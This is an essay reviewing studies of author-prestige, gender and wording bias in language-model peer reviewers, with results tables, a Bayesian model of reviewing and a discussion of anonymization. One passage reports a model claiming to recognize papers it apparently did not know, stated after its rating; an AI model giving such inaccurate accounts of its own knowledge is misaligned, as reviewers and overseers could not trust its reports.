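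Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, tested the effect of an author's fame using 330 recent economics papers, three from each of 110 journals. They made 27 versions of each paper. One was anonymous. Ten carried the names of top-ranked economists, five men and five women, chosen from the rankings of RePEc, a public database of economics research. Another ten carried randomly generated names, five male and five female, for people with no academic position. The last six varied the institution.

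Four models each rated every version once, for 8,910 ratings per model. Each was prompted to act as a reviewer for one of the five most prestigious economics journals and to use a six-point scale, from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is). The first four columns below give the change in rating from the anonymous version. For comparison, the last column gives the difference in rating between papers from journals ranked 76th to 100th and papers from the top 25.

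| Model | Famous men | Famous women | Random men | Random women | Lower-ranked journals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +0.39 | +0.29 | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.61 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.40 | +0.35 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | +0.23 | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.27 |

Three of the four models gave famous authors a clear bonus. For GPT-4o mini and LLaMA, the bonus for a famous man's name was about 85% of the gap between the top journals and the lowest-ranked group. In all three models, that bonus was larger than the one for Harvard or MIT. Claude, the fourth model, gave a small bonus for MIT and none for fame.

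Pataranutaporn and colleagues' statement that random names made no difference compared with anonymity is right for Gemma and LLaMA, but not for GPT-4o mini or Claude. In their regression results, GPT-4o mini added about 0.1 points for random names and Claude took off 0.08 points for random women's names. Both effects are small but statistically significant. These models mainly rewarded fame, whereas the human reviewers studied by Huber and colleagues also marked the paper down when they saw an unknown author's name.

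The random names belonged to nobody in economics, so this experiment can't show whether the models gave higher ratings for fame or for being a recognisable economist. Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge this, but fame is the more likely explanation because they also report that, in an earlier version of their study that included lesser-known economists, the models rated prominent ones significantly higher.

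They also report a penalty for famous women. In the three models that gave famous authors a bonus, a famous woman's name raised the same paper's score by 0.05 to 0.10 points less than a famous man's. But the five men may be better known than the five women. Random female names did about as well as random male ones in those three models, which is evidence against a general penalty for women.

The models could still tell good papers from weak ones, at least if journal rank is a fair guide to quality. In a separate experiment on anonymous papers, all four rated papers from higher-ranked journals more highly, including within nearly all subfields. In the experiment with names, papers from unranked open-access journals scored 1.0 to 1.4 points below papers from the top 25, a much larger difference than any name made.

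The ratings were less impressive in other ways. LLaMA's average for the anonymous papers was 5.72 out of 6, so it recommended nearly everything for a top-five journal with hardly any changes. After an adjustment for length, GPT-4o mini's ratings of 120 fake papers written by other language models were about half a point higher than its ratings of papers from the top 25 journals. Sorting published papers by quality is apparently easier than recognizing fake ones.

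### Turing Award winners

An earlier experiment, *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4o and 500 machine-learning papers. The team placed the authors' names and affiliations between the title and the abstract. They then replaced the affiliations with top universities (MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford or Oxford) or well-known companies (Google Research, Microsoft Research, Meta or OpenAI), or replaced the authors' names with those of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, all winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science.

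GPT-4o wrote a review of each version but did not score it. A second model, which the team had trained on real reviews and their ratings, read the review and estimated a rating from 1 to 10. The share of papers rated 6 or higher was originally 36.8%, and rose to 40.8% with the famous universities, 41.6% with the companies and 41.2% with the laureates. Since the second model based its rating on the review alone, the names must have changed the text of GPT-4o's reviews.

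With the laureates' names, the increase is a net 22 papers out of 500. Ye and colleagues don't report how many papers moved in each direction, so it's hard to judge whether chance explains the increase. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if 30 papers moved up and 8 moved down, but a plausible one if the numbers were 100 and 78. The comparison also starts from the papers' real authors, some of whom presumably worked at famous institutions already, which would make the measured effect too small. The result points in the same direction as the later ones but is little help in estimating the size of the bias.

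### Seniority and publication record

Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran two further comparisons in their audit of nine models. In one, they described the author as either a senior principal investigator (the head of a research group) or an undergraduate. In the other, they credited the author with either 100 publications at top venues or none. They kept the name, university and paper the same.

Here are the hard-rating results for six of the models, averaged over accepted and rejected papers and over higher- and lower-ranked universities. The remaining comparisons were ties.

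| Model | Senior researcher wins | Undergraduate wins | 100 publications wins | No publications wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 43.7% | 4.0% | 29.4% | 7.5% |
| Mistral Small | 32.5% | 1.2% | 36.5% | 1.6% |
| QwQ 32B | 29.0% | 6.7% | 44.4% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2% | 4.0% | 41.3% | 0.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 13.9% | 0.4% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3% | 0.4% | 19.0% | 0.4% |

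The effects of publication record and seniority are much more one-sided than the effects of affiliation. GPT-4o mini gave the unpublished author a higher rating in only about one comparison in 250. Across all nine models, the author with 100 publications won more often in every one of the 36 combinations of model, paper group and university group. The senior researcher won more often in 35 of the 36 and tied in the other.

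The size of the effect varies more than Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest. They write that every model preferred the long publication record in at least 20–50% of comparisons, but Ministral 8B did so in at most 11.1% and Llama 3.1 8B in at most 14.3%. Each percentage is a multiple of 1/63, so each appears to come from only 63 papers.

The cues are more blatant than those on a real title page, which rarely describes an author as an undergraduate and never lists "0 top-tier publications". Like the "world-leading lab" sentence that Wang and colleagues used, these cues are most relevant to reviewing systems that look up authors or attach their profiles to the paper.

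### The Bayesian account

There is a simple statistical reason why a reviewer might use information about the author. No reviewer can check everything in a paper. The code might have a bug and the theorem might have a gap, so a reviewer's reading of the paper is an uncertain measurement of its quality. If papers by one group of authors have been better on average, that average is a second piece of evidence. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for combining prior expectations with new evidence, gives

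$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{reading} + (1 - w) \times \text{group average}$$

Here the reading is the score that the text alone suggests, and the group average is the score the reviewer expects from such authors. The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. If quality within a group and errors in reading both follow a normal distribution, then

$$w = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where *σ_q* is the spread of true quality within the group and *σ_e* is the typical size of a reading error. A reviewer who makes few errors has a *w* close to 1 and can nearly ignore who the author is.

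Suppose two papers both read as a 6, but the reviewer expects 6.5 from one author's group and 5.5 from the other's.

| Weight on the reading | Paper from the stronger group | Paper from the weaker group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.5 |
| *w* = 0.8 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 0.2 |

The gap is always (1 − *w*) times the difference between the group averages, so excellent papers gain or lose as much as poor ones. Wang and colleagues found a penalty for low prestige at every level of quality and took this as a sign of a fundamental flaw, but a reviewer following this formula would produce the same pattern.

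A language model doesn't need to do this sum explicitly. Its training text includes many papers with names and affiliations attached, along with the praise, prizes and citations that some of those researchers have received. In learning to predict this text, the model learns what usually goes with a famous name, and it may use that association when it predicts what a review would say. The evidence on whether models behave as the formula predicts is mixed.

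### Does the evidence fit?

This account holds only if a model expects different things from different authors. Howell and colleagues looked for such expectations by asking gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to invent academic CVs. It generated five for every combination of name, university and field in their reviewing experiment, 8,000 in total.

The regression results imply that invented researchers at the two lower-prestige universities had about 63% fewer publications and 74% fewer citations than those at Harvard and Stanford. They were also far less likely to have tenure, a permanent academic post. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive American institutions. So the model has learned a strong association between prestige and success, which for tenure is the opposite of the real pattern.

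This is good evidence that an OpenAI model holds such expectations, but weaker evidence that they cause the bias in reviews, because GPT-4o mini wrote the reviews and a different model wrote the CVs. A model can also produce a stereotype when asked to invent a career but not use it when asked to judge a paper.

The review texts give a more direct view. Some of the QwQ 32B reasoning that Macharla Vasu and colleagues print almost describes the formula. For one theoretical paper, the reasoning included the remark that the author was from MIT, "so maybe the work is more likely to be rigorous". For another, it treated MIT as a sign that the implementation was solid. A Savannah State affiliation led to doubt about whether a dataset could be top-tier, until the reasoning raised the possibility that the authors had collaborated with others. For one paper from Midlands State, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's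 concern about resources extended to reproducibility. Rigour, implementation and reproducibility are hard to check from the text of a paper, so a reviewer would fall back on the author's reputation to judge them.

But QwQ 32B also called the University of Lagos "a good institution" and Rostock "a credible institution", and scored the papers higher with those affiliations than with Carnegie Mellon and MIT. Some of these remarks may be little more than habit, and a model's written reasoning isn't proof of what determined its score.

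The formula also predicts that a name should matter less when the model has better evidence about the paper. Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran a related test by varying how much of each paper Gemma could read. With only 0.1% or 1% of the text, its ratings stayed at around 3.0 whatever the journal. With half the text or more, it rated papers from better journals clearly higher. A reviewer with almost nothing to read should indeed give every paper the same average score. But the papers were anonymous, so the test can't show whether a famous name would have mattered more when the model had less to read.

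Results from Alharbi fit the formula less well. Those two models read papers poorly, missing most of the planted errors, and half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway. The formula therefore predicts that they would rely heavily on the author's institution, but the institution changed their scores by only about 0.06 points. Perhaps the models only weakly associated institutions with paper quality, or perhaps their scores hardly responded to anything. Either explanation would make the result consistent with the formula, but if the formula can be made to fit any result afterwards, this result is a weak test of it.

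The seniority results provide another partial test. If a model already infers from the university that an author is probably good, a senior title should add less. In the audit by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the senior researcher's lead over the undergraduate was larger at lower-ranked universities in 15 of 18 comparisons, as expected. The lead from a stronger publication record was larger at lower-ranked universities in nine comparisons, smaller in eight and equal in one, so there is no sign of the same pattern.

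Anonymous papers are the clearest case that doesn't fit the formula. A reviewer who doesn't know the author should expect roughly the average across all authors, so learning the name should raise some scores and lower others. But in the experiment by Howell and colleagues, GPT-4o mini scored even papers from lower-prestige universities above anonymous ones. It also recommended rejecting the anonymous versions more often (8.2% against 7.2%). It may treat a missing author as a bad sign, since real papers nearly always name their authors. The formula can't account for that unless "anonymous" counts as another group with a low average.

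The Bayesian account explains why the bias usually favours prestigious authors, and it matches some of what the models write. It doesn't predict the size of the bias in a given model, and a model may not weigh the evidence as carefully as the formula requires.

### Gender and post-training

Gender effects, unlike prestige effects, had no consistent direction in the audit by Macharla Vasu and colleagues. Mistral Small favoured women. When the affiliation was the University of Gondar, the female name won 10.1% of comparisons on accepted papers and the male name won 5.1%. QwQ 32B also favoured women in three of four conditions, by about six percentage points in each. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite favoured men in two conditions and was nearly neutral in the other two.

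Howell and colleagues suggest that post-training, which includes alignment training, may have reduced the gender effects, and sometimes reversed them, without changing the prestige effects. Developers use post-training partly to remove prejudice about gender and race, but they don't train models to ignore the difference between Harvard and Bridgewater State. In support, Howell and colleagues cite a hiring audit that found a slight preference for women and non-White candidates.

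The invented CVs seem to support this too. Men had tenure in 54.6% of them and women in 31.1%, a wider gap than the real one among full-time American faculty (53.7% and 40.8%). Yet an author being a woman changed the average review score by at most 0.2%. The model seems to have the stereotype but to have learned not to use it when judging a paper.

The small penalty for women may have a simpler explanation than a correction in post-training. The gender gap in the CVs is big, but the prestige gap is far bigger. On the logarithmic scale that Howell and colleagues use, the gap in publications and citations between women and men is only about a fifth of the gap between lower- and higher-prestige universities. If the same expectations drove the editor scores, a prestige penalty of 1.0% should come with a penalty of about 0.2% for women, which matches the 0.2% they found.

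The same calculation predicts a penalty of 0.2% for Black authors, and the actual penalty was again 0.2%. It fails for Hispanic and Asian authors, who should have lost about 0.3% each but lost nothing. Post-training may explain the mismatch, or the CVs from one model may be a poor guide to the reviews from another. But gpt-4.1-nano had also been through post-training and still gave women worse careers.

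The hypothesis is plausible, but the support for it is thin, because it rests on comparing different cues in finished models.

### Useful information or prejudice

If prestigious authors write better papers on average, a reviewer who takes names into account will score papers more accurately on average. Under the formula's assumptions, no other way of combining the reading with the group average has a smaller expected squared error. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Laband and Piette, which found that journals more readily accepted papers by authors connected to the editors, but that these papers also attracted more citations. Editors who favour certain authors may therefore know something useful about the quality of their work.

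Howell and colleagues reject this defence for their own experiment, but their argument proves less than they claim. They say that every version of a paper had the same content, so the university carried no information about the work and any effect it had was bias.

The model received one version at a time, so it couldn't detect that the versions were identical apart from the author's name. The author's record may still be relevant to a reader who can't check the code or the data. An experiment with identical papers shows that the name changed the score, but not whether a reader with limited evidence was wrong to use it.

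The CVs give Howell and colleagues a better argument. Prior expectations improve accuracy only if they are roughly right, and a model whose expectations about tenure are backwards may well be wrong about papers too. The size of the effect also counts against the model. GPT-4o mini rated papers by famous men about 0.3 points higher than papers by random men. If *w* is 0.8, the formula implies an expected difference of 1.5 points on a six-point scale, which is more than the 1.2-point gap in its ratings between the top 25 journals and unranked ones. If *w* is 0.5, an expected difference of 0.6 points is enough, but then the model judges papers rather unreliably.

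Even a reviewer with correct expectations treats some authors unfairly. Suppose two papers both deserve a 7, and the reviewer reads them correctly on average, with *w* = 0.5 and the same group averages as before. The paper from the stronger group gets 6.75 and the one from the weaker group gets 6.25. The scores are as accurate as possible across all papers, but an outstanding paper by an obscure author reliably scores lower than an equally good one by a famous author. A conference can't have both this accuracy and equal scores for equally good papers unless the groups have the same average or the reviewer makes no errors.

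The expectations can also sustain themselves. AlDahoul and colleagues describe the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the tendency of already recognised scientists to receive more than their share of credit. If reviewers accept more papers because the authors are well known, those acceptances become part of the record that later reviewers use to justify favourable reviews.

The editor usually sees the author's name too. Suppose the reviewer has already used the name and scored the two papers that both read as a 6 at 6.25 and 5.75. An editor who assumes the reviewer didn't use the name, and again gives half the weight to the group averages, gets 6.375 and 5.625. The gap has grown from 0.5 to 0.75, although nobody has learned anything new about either paper. With a cut-off of 5.7, the second paper would pass on the reviewer's score but fail on the editor's. So even someone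 who thinks prestige is useful information should want it to count only once.

In Pataranutaporn and colleagues' mathematical model of an editor's decision, the language model scores anonymous text, and the editor then adds an allowance for the author's prominence. This avoids counting prominence twice, which would happen if the language model also saw the author's name.

Human editors do seem to make some allowance for prestige. In the ICLR data behind *Bias at the Borderline*, reviewers' scores for borderline papers hardly differed by prestige, and the small differences were not significant after correction. But area chairs accepted low-prestige papers less often, by 1.7 percentage points in one half of the data and 3.2 in the other. This finding is uncertain because it has less support under a stricter permutation test, which shuffles the prestige labels at random. If it is right, prestige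 affects ICLR decisions mainly at the last step, and a language-model reviewer that also rewards prestige would give high-prestige papers another advantage before the area chair looks at them.

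## Hiding author identity and instructing the model to ignore it

The obvious way to stop a model from rewarding prestige is to remove author names from the papers it reviews. This mostly requires editing text, and a conference can check whether it worked. But the model may still know or guess who wrote a paper, and removing every clue to the authors also removes material that a reviewer needs.

### Removing the names

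Anonymizing a paper starts with removing the author block under the title, along with email addresses and affiliation footnotes. The next step is removing the acknowledgements, because they name funders and colleagues. Alharbi also cropped the page headers, because in the final version of an accepted paper they include the conference's name, which reveals the decision.

A PDF can also identify its author in a metadata field, and the file name often includes a surname. Converting the paper to plain text and giving it a neutral file name removes both. In Popov's experiment, a name in the file name was enough to change the ratings.

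In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) anonymized more than 100,000 papers to train models that predict whether a conference accepted a paper. They recompiled arXiv papers from source with each conference's anonymous template. They then removed any remaining text that identified the authors. For models that read images of pages, they painted over the same regions in white.

Links to code can also reveal who wrote a paper, because a repository's address usually includes a username. Linking to an anonymous copy avoids this, and reviewers that can run code can still run it.

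Self-citations are harder to hide. "In our earlier work [12]" identifies the authors to anyone who looks up reference 12. Rewriting the sentence in the third person hides the connection, but a paper that cites one research group fifteen times still gives a strong hint about who wrote it. Alharbi and Konan and colleagues deleted the whole reference list to avoid this problem, but a reviewer needs that list to see whether the authors know the closest earlier work, and therefore whether the paper is as new as they claim.

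Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, provides a rough test of how removing references affects reviews. Guo had twenty models review submissions to ICLR 2027, also without their references. When Guo restored the references and appendices and lifted a length limit, three of the models gave the same rating in 67 of 68 cases. This is weak evidence that removing references is harmless, because those models rated nearly every paper a 2 on a four-point scale and might not have reacted to any change. Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards also criticized novelty in 46% to 83% of their reviews, although they had no reference list to check. They presumably relied on memory or on the paper's own account of earlier work. Keeping the list and rewriting only the sentences that identify the authors seems a better compromise.

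A system that searches the web for related work, as the AAAI system did, can reveal who wrote an anonymized paper, because a search for the paper's title may bring up a preprint with the authors' names on it. Guo found an arXiv version with a matching title for 1,144 of 3,997 ICLR 2027 submissions, or 29%, and so learned who had written them. To prevent this, the system would have to discard any page that matches the paper and remove author names from the rest before the reviewing model reads them. Guo turned web search off, which is safer but prevents the model from looking up earlier work.

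A conference can enforce anonymity more strictly with a model than with a person. Organisers can't stop a human reviewer from searching for the title online or remembering a talk. A model receives only the input the system sends, so the organisers can save that input and search it for every author's name, university and username. Howell and colleagues make this argument for blinding models, and in their own experiment each request began with no stored memory of earlier ones.

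The argument applies only to official systems, though. A reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot may leave the names in or have web search switched on. Guo cites a survey at ICML 2026 in which 22.5% of the reviewers who were forbidden to use language models said they had used one anyway.

### What the model already knows

Editing the input can't remove what a model learned in training. GPT-4o-mini could identify who wrote six of the papers that Howell and colleagues used, although it had no internet access. *PNAS* had published the papers after the model's training data ended, but preprints and press coverage had circulated earlier. The team disguised the titles and abstracts, which is a sensible precaution in an experiment, but a conference that did the same would be reviewing text that the submitting researchers hadn't written. Even when a model can't name an author, its memory may still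 affect the score.

Some recent models recognize far more papers than others. Guo gave them only the titles of 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 15 each from oral presentations, posters, rejections and withdrawals. Claude Opus 5.5 recognized 28 and named a first author for 27, all correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized 24 and named all 24 first authors correctly. Neither reported recognizing any of 20 invented titles. Opus 4.6, released seven months before Opus 5.5, recognized only one of the 60, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra recognized none.

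All 60 papers had been public for some time. Of 30 papers still under review, Opus 5.5 recognized two and Fable 5.2 recognized one. Opus 5.5 recognized 10 of the 30 rejected or withdrawn papers, and authors often resubmit such papers to another conference. The leak therefore seems small for new papers and larger for resubmitted ones.

A model can also guess an author without remembering the paper. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave two open models the titles and abstracts of papers from 2024 and 2025, chosen to postdate the models' training data. Each paper came with a list of five possible authors, only one of whom had written it. When the other four worked on similar topics, Qwen2.5-72B ranked the real author first for 42% of papers, against 20% for random guessing. When the other four came from a broad range of fields, it was right for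 69%, so the topic was a large part of the clue.

Gloire and Mitra's comparison of the models with people is doubtful. Twenty graduate researchers judged five papers each and ranked the right author first 11% of the time, about half as often as random guessing would. They were also well below chance at placing the author in the top two, three or four. This suggests a problem with the task or its scoring, so the models' nearly fourfold advantage probably doesn't show that they are better than people at identifying authors. The more useful finding is that Qwen2.5-72B did about twice as well as chance.

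Even that figure overstates the threat to an ordinary review, because nobody gives the reviewer a list of five names. When Gloire and Mitra first asked models to name likely authors freely, the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. But a model can show prestige bias without identifying an author. It might infer from the amount of computing in the experiments that a paper comes from a large industrial laboratory, and favour it for that reason.

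### Does recognition change the review?

A model that can identify authors won't necessarily score their papers differently. Guo's reviews offer some evidence on this, although they measure recognition of the paper, not its author. The model ended each review by giving its rating and then stating whether it recognized the paper.

Opus 4.6 claimed to recognize 11 of 39 papers from ICLR 2026 and rated all 11 as acceptable. Based on its ratings of similar papers that it didn't claim to recognize, about five would be expected, so recognition seems at first to have more than doubled its acceptance rate. ICLR had rejected three of the 11, and another had been withdrawn.

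But Opus 4.6 probably wasn't familiar with these papers, because it recognized none of them in separate tests that gave it only their titles. It also claimed to recognize 19 submissions to ICLR 2027, all of which first appeared on arXiv three to nine months after the model's release. The claim came after the rating in the output, so a high rating may have made the model more likely to claim familiarity.

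Opus 5.5 does remember many of these papers, and it showed no such pattern. It claimed to recognize the paper in 14 reviews and rated five of those papers acceptable, the number predicted from its other ratings. Fourteen papers are too few to rule out a modest effect.

Konan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 recognized many of their test papers but predicted the conference's decisions no more accurately for those than for the others, which suggests that remembered decisions weren't helping it. The result is weaker evidence against favouritism, because half of the test papers were accepted and half were rejected. A model that raised its scores for every author it recognized would get more of the accepted papers right and more of the rejected ones wrong, so its accuracy might not change.

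A direct test would need two anonymous versions of each paper: the original, and one with the title and abstract disguised so that the model can't name the authors. It would also need famous authors and little-known ones, all of whom the model can identify from the original. The effect of recognizing a famous author is then

$$E = (\bar{s}_{\text{original}} - \bar{s}_{\text{disguised}})_{\text{famous}} - (\bar{s}_{\text{original}} - \bar{s}_{\text{disguised}})_{\text{little-known}}$$

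where each *s̄* is an average score. If the disguise itself changes scores by the same amount in both groups, the subtraction cancels that change. Howell and colleagues had both versions of the six papers that GPT-4o-mini recognized, but six papers are far too few for this comparison.

### Anonymity in human review

Human review provides better evidence about outcomes, because publishers have tried anonymity on real submissions. IOP Publishing introduced a policy across its 57 physical-science journals that encouraged authors to anonymize their papers. *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities* (Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2022) estimated the policy's effect using 156,015 submissions and measured prestige by the first author's citations.

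| First author's prestige | Change in positive reviews | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +2.4% | +5.6% |
| Middle | −1.8% | −4.6% |
| High | −1.0% (not significant) | −2.2% (not significant) |

IOP didn't check whether authors had removed their names, and only 19% of the most prestigious authors chose to anonymize. The estimates measure the policy's effect on all authors, including those who left their names on, so compulsory anonymity might have a larger effect. Low uptake may also be why the most prestigious authors appear to have lost less than the middle group, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that they did.

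Howell and colleagues cite a randomized trial at a leading economics journal in which double-blind review reduced acceptance rates for authors from top-ranked institutions. *Causal inference with textual data* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of 5,027 ICLR papers in which the most prestigious authors' scores fell after the conference switched from single-blind to double-blind review.

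Chen and colleagues compared papers with similar content and reviewer ratings among 5,313 borderline ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2022. Area chairs were, if anything, less likely to accept papers from high-ranking institutions (odds ratio 0.82, 95% interval 0.67 to 1.00). *Bias at the Borderline* found the opposite tendency in a partly overlapping set of ICLR papers. Both effects are small, and the two studies define a top institution differently, so it is unclear whether area chairs favor or disfavor papers from top institutions.

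A voluntary policy like IOP's could backfire with a language-model reviewer. GPT-4o-mini scored anonymous papers slightly lower than named ones, so an obscure author who chose anonymity would have received a slightly lower score. A missing name may also suggest that the author is from a less prestigious institution. Chen and colleagues cite a study of 128,454 articles at Nature-branded journals, in which authors from such institutions were more likely to choose double-blind review. If every paper is anonymous, the penalty applies to all of them and the ranking stays fair, although the conference would need to adjust any cut-off it had set using named papers.

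### Instructions, swapped names and training data

Telling a model to ignore the author's name is easier than removing it. Howell and colleagues advise against relying on such instructions, citing Karvonen and Marks (2025) and Nguyen and Tan (2025) as evidence that fairness instructions are unreliable. Karvonen and Marks studied hiring, and Nguyen and Tan studied race in admissions and hiring, so neither study tested paper review. Their results are a reason for caution, but an instruction to ignore a famous university could work better or worse than one to ignore race.

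Studies of reviewing provide only indirect evidence on whether such instructions work. In one review, QwQ 32B wrote a reminder not to let an unfamiliar university bias its judgment, but still gave a lower score. Guo told two versions of Claude Opus that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions and asked them to rate roughly the top 30% as acceptable. The share rated acceptable rose from 82% to 92% for Opus 4.6 and stayed at 12% for Opus 5.5.

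Instructions may work better when they ask for a specific check. When Alharbi told models to compare the numbers in the abstract with the results, and the claims about figures with the figures, the models found 22.2% of planted errors, up from 12.1%. Telling a model to ignore the author doesn't give it a comparable check to carry out.

Testing such an instruction requires reviewing each paper under two affiliations, both with and without the instruction. The instruction's effect is the change in *D*, the average score gap between the affiliations. This effect is hard to detect when the bias is small. Suppose that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as in the earlier invented example. With a thousand papers and one run of each of the four combinations, the change in *D* would have a standard error of at least 0.03. If the instruction halved a 0.1-point bias, *D*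 would change by only 0.05, which the experiment could easily miss.

Another option is to leave a name on the paper but cancel its effect. The system scores the paper under *K* invented identities and averages the results:

$$\bar{s}(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(p, a_k)$$

Here *s(p, aₖ)* is the score of paper *p* under identity *aₖ*. If every paper gets the same *K* identities, the real author's name isn't used and can't affect the score. If the system instead averages the real author with *K* − 1 standard identities, a score gap of *D* shrinks only to *D/K*. With a one-point gap and four identities, a quarter of a point would remain.

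Reviewing a paper under *K* different identities takes *K* times as much compute as a single review and produces *K* different texts, which someone then has to combine or choose between. Reviewing an anonymous paper *K* times takes the same compute and also averages out random variation. Swapping identities is worthwhile mainly when a missing author distorts a model's reviews, as seems to happen with GPT-4o-mini. Neither method helps if the model has memorized who wrote the paper.

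Developers can also remove names from the data they use to train a reviewer. Konan and colleagues trained their PaperScorer models only on anonymous papers and the conferences' decisions, so the models couldn't learn to accept papers based on a laboratory's name. The best version correctly predicted 68% of ICLR decisions on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, 2.7 percentage points more than the best general-purpose model they tested. The models could therefore still learn to predict decisions without the names.

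In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained a reviewing model on papers as first submitted to ICLR 2025. Those versions shouldn't name their authors, because ICLR's reviewing is double-blind. Part of the training rewarded the model for scores close to the human reviewers' average.

This kind of training doesn't erase what a model learned earlier. PaperScorer and ProReviewer both start from general-purpose models, which have probably already learned which universities are famous. PaperScorer's 68% accuracy doesn't measure how a title page from Harvard would affect its judgments, so it's safer to keep giving such models anonymous papers. Human scores and decisions may also pass on a bias towards prestige indirectly. If reviewers recognized famous laboratories and favoured them, a model trained to imitate those reviewers could learn to favour the laboratories' usual topics or the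 scale of their experiments, even if it never saw a name.

Anonymization also leaves the authors' wording unchanged. A model that prefers confident claims will still respond to them when names are hidden, and an anonymous rebuttal can still sway it. Removing the wording or the rebuttal too would take away part of what the model has to assess.

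## Confident and cautious wording

Anonymous papers still differ in how certain their authors sound. Hedges are words or phrases, such as "may", "suggests" or "likely", that make a claim sound less certain. Boosters, such as "clearly" or "certainly", make it sound more certain. Experimenters test whether this wording affects a language-model reviewer by rewriting a paper with more hedges or more boosters while keeping its methods, numbers and citations the same.

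Suppose a team finds that a new image filter makes errors on 9% of images, compared with 12% for the old filter. It could describe this invented result in three ways:

| Wording | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Cautious | The new filter may reduce errors. |
| Neutral | The new filter reduces errors. |
| Bold | The new filter clearly reduces errors. |

The right wording depends on how many images the team tested. With 200 images for each filter, the difference is 18 errors against 24, which could easily be chance, so "may" is accurate and "clearly" overstates the result. With 20,000 images for each filter, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and "may" understates the result. A hedge is part of the scientific content when it conveys how strong the evidence is, so adding "may" to a well-supported result changes that content, even if every number stays the same.

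Hedges can also give a reviewer information that isn't in the tables. Authors know about failed runs and odd-looking data that a reviewer can't check, so a reviewer could reasonably trust a result less when its authors sound unsure. In a rewriting experiment, the added hedges don't reflect the authors' doubts, but the reviewer can't know that.

Hedges in published articles seem to follow the evidence, at least roughly. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, to assess the wording of articles from many fields. The model found hedges in nearly all articles in most fields, but less often in two journals, *Fractal and Fractional* and *Electronics*, possibly because mathematical results don't need them. It rated claims weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences.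 Its ratings may partly reflect an article's topic rather than its wording, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Changing a claim's scope more clearly changes the content. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) changed a claim that a system outperformed text-only baselines and earlier speech models to "outperforms all existing models". They treated the altered paper as flawed and expected its score to fall. A fair test of wording has to make claims more or less certain without changing their scope, which is hard to do throughout hundreds of papers.

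### Rewriting 504 papers

Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Style over Substance?* with 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, drawn equally from 21 sub-fields. ICLR had accepted half of them. Vasu also led the audit of nine models described earlier. The team removed the authors' names and the appendices and converted the rest to text, so the reviewers saw figure captions but no figures.

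Claude Opus 5 then rewrote each paper, section by section, in a confident version and a cautious one. Its instructions were to keep every number, citation and technical term, to keep roughly the same length, and not to alter the certainty of statements about other people's work. Six models reviewed one version at a time and rated it from 1 to 10. Here are the percentages of papers on which each version got the higher rating, and on which only one version reached the acceptance threshold of 4.5:

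| Reviewer | Confident higher | Cautious higher | Only confident accepted | Only cautious accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six preferences are statistically significant. Many of the changed decisions are noise, especially for Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose ratings of an identical text varied with a standard deviation of 1.24 points. The difference between the last two columns is a better measure of the effect. Confident wording raised the share of accepted papers by about 5 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, 12 for GLM and 18 for Claude Sonnet. Gemma and Qwen rated nearly every paper well above the threshold, so wording changed their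 scores but almost none of their decisions.

The preference appeared for both accepted and rejected papers, although for Gemini it was not significant among the rejected ones. Claude Sonnet had the most lopsided preference of all six models, favoring the confident version seven times as often as the cautious one, even though its ratings were the closest to those of human reviewers among the three proprietary models.

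### Native and non-native English

Vasu and colleagues also had Opus 5 rewrite each paper twice, once in the style of a native English speaker and once in the style of a non-native speaker. The non-native version had a narrower vocabulary and fewer kinds of sentence, but no spelling or grammatical mistakes.

This made almost no difference to the ratings. GPT-5.5 preferred the native version on 17% of papers and the non-native version on 14%, while Claude Sonnet preferred the native version on 19% and the non-native version on 21%. None of the six differences was significant. Four of the models gave the native version slightly better marks for clarity, but this didn't carry over to the overall rating.

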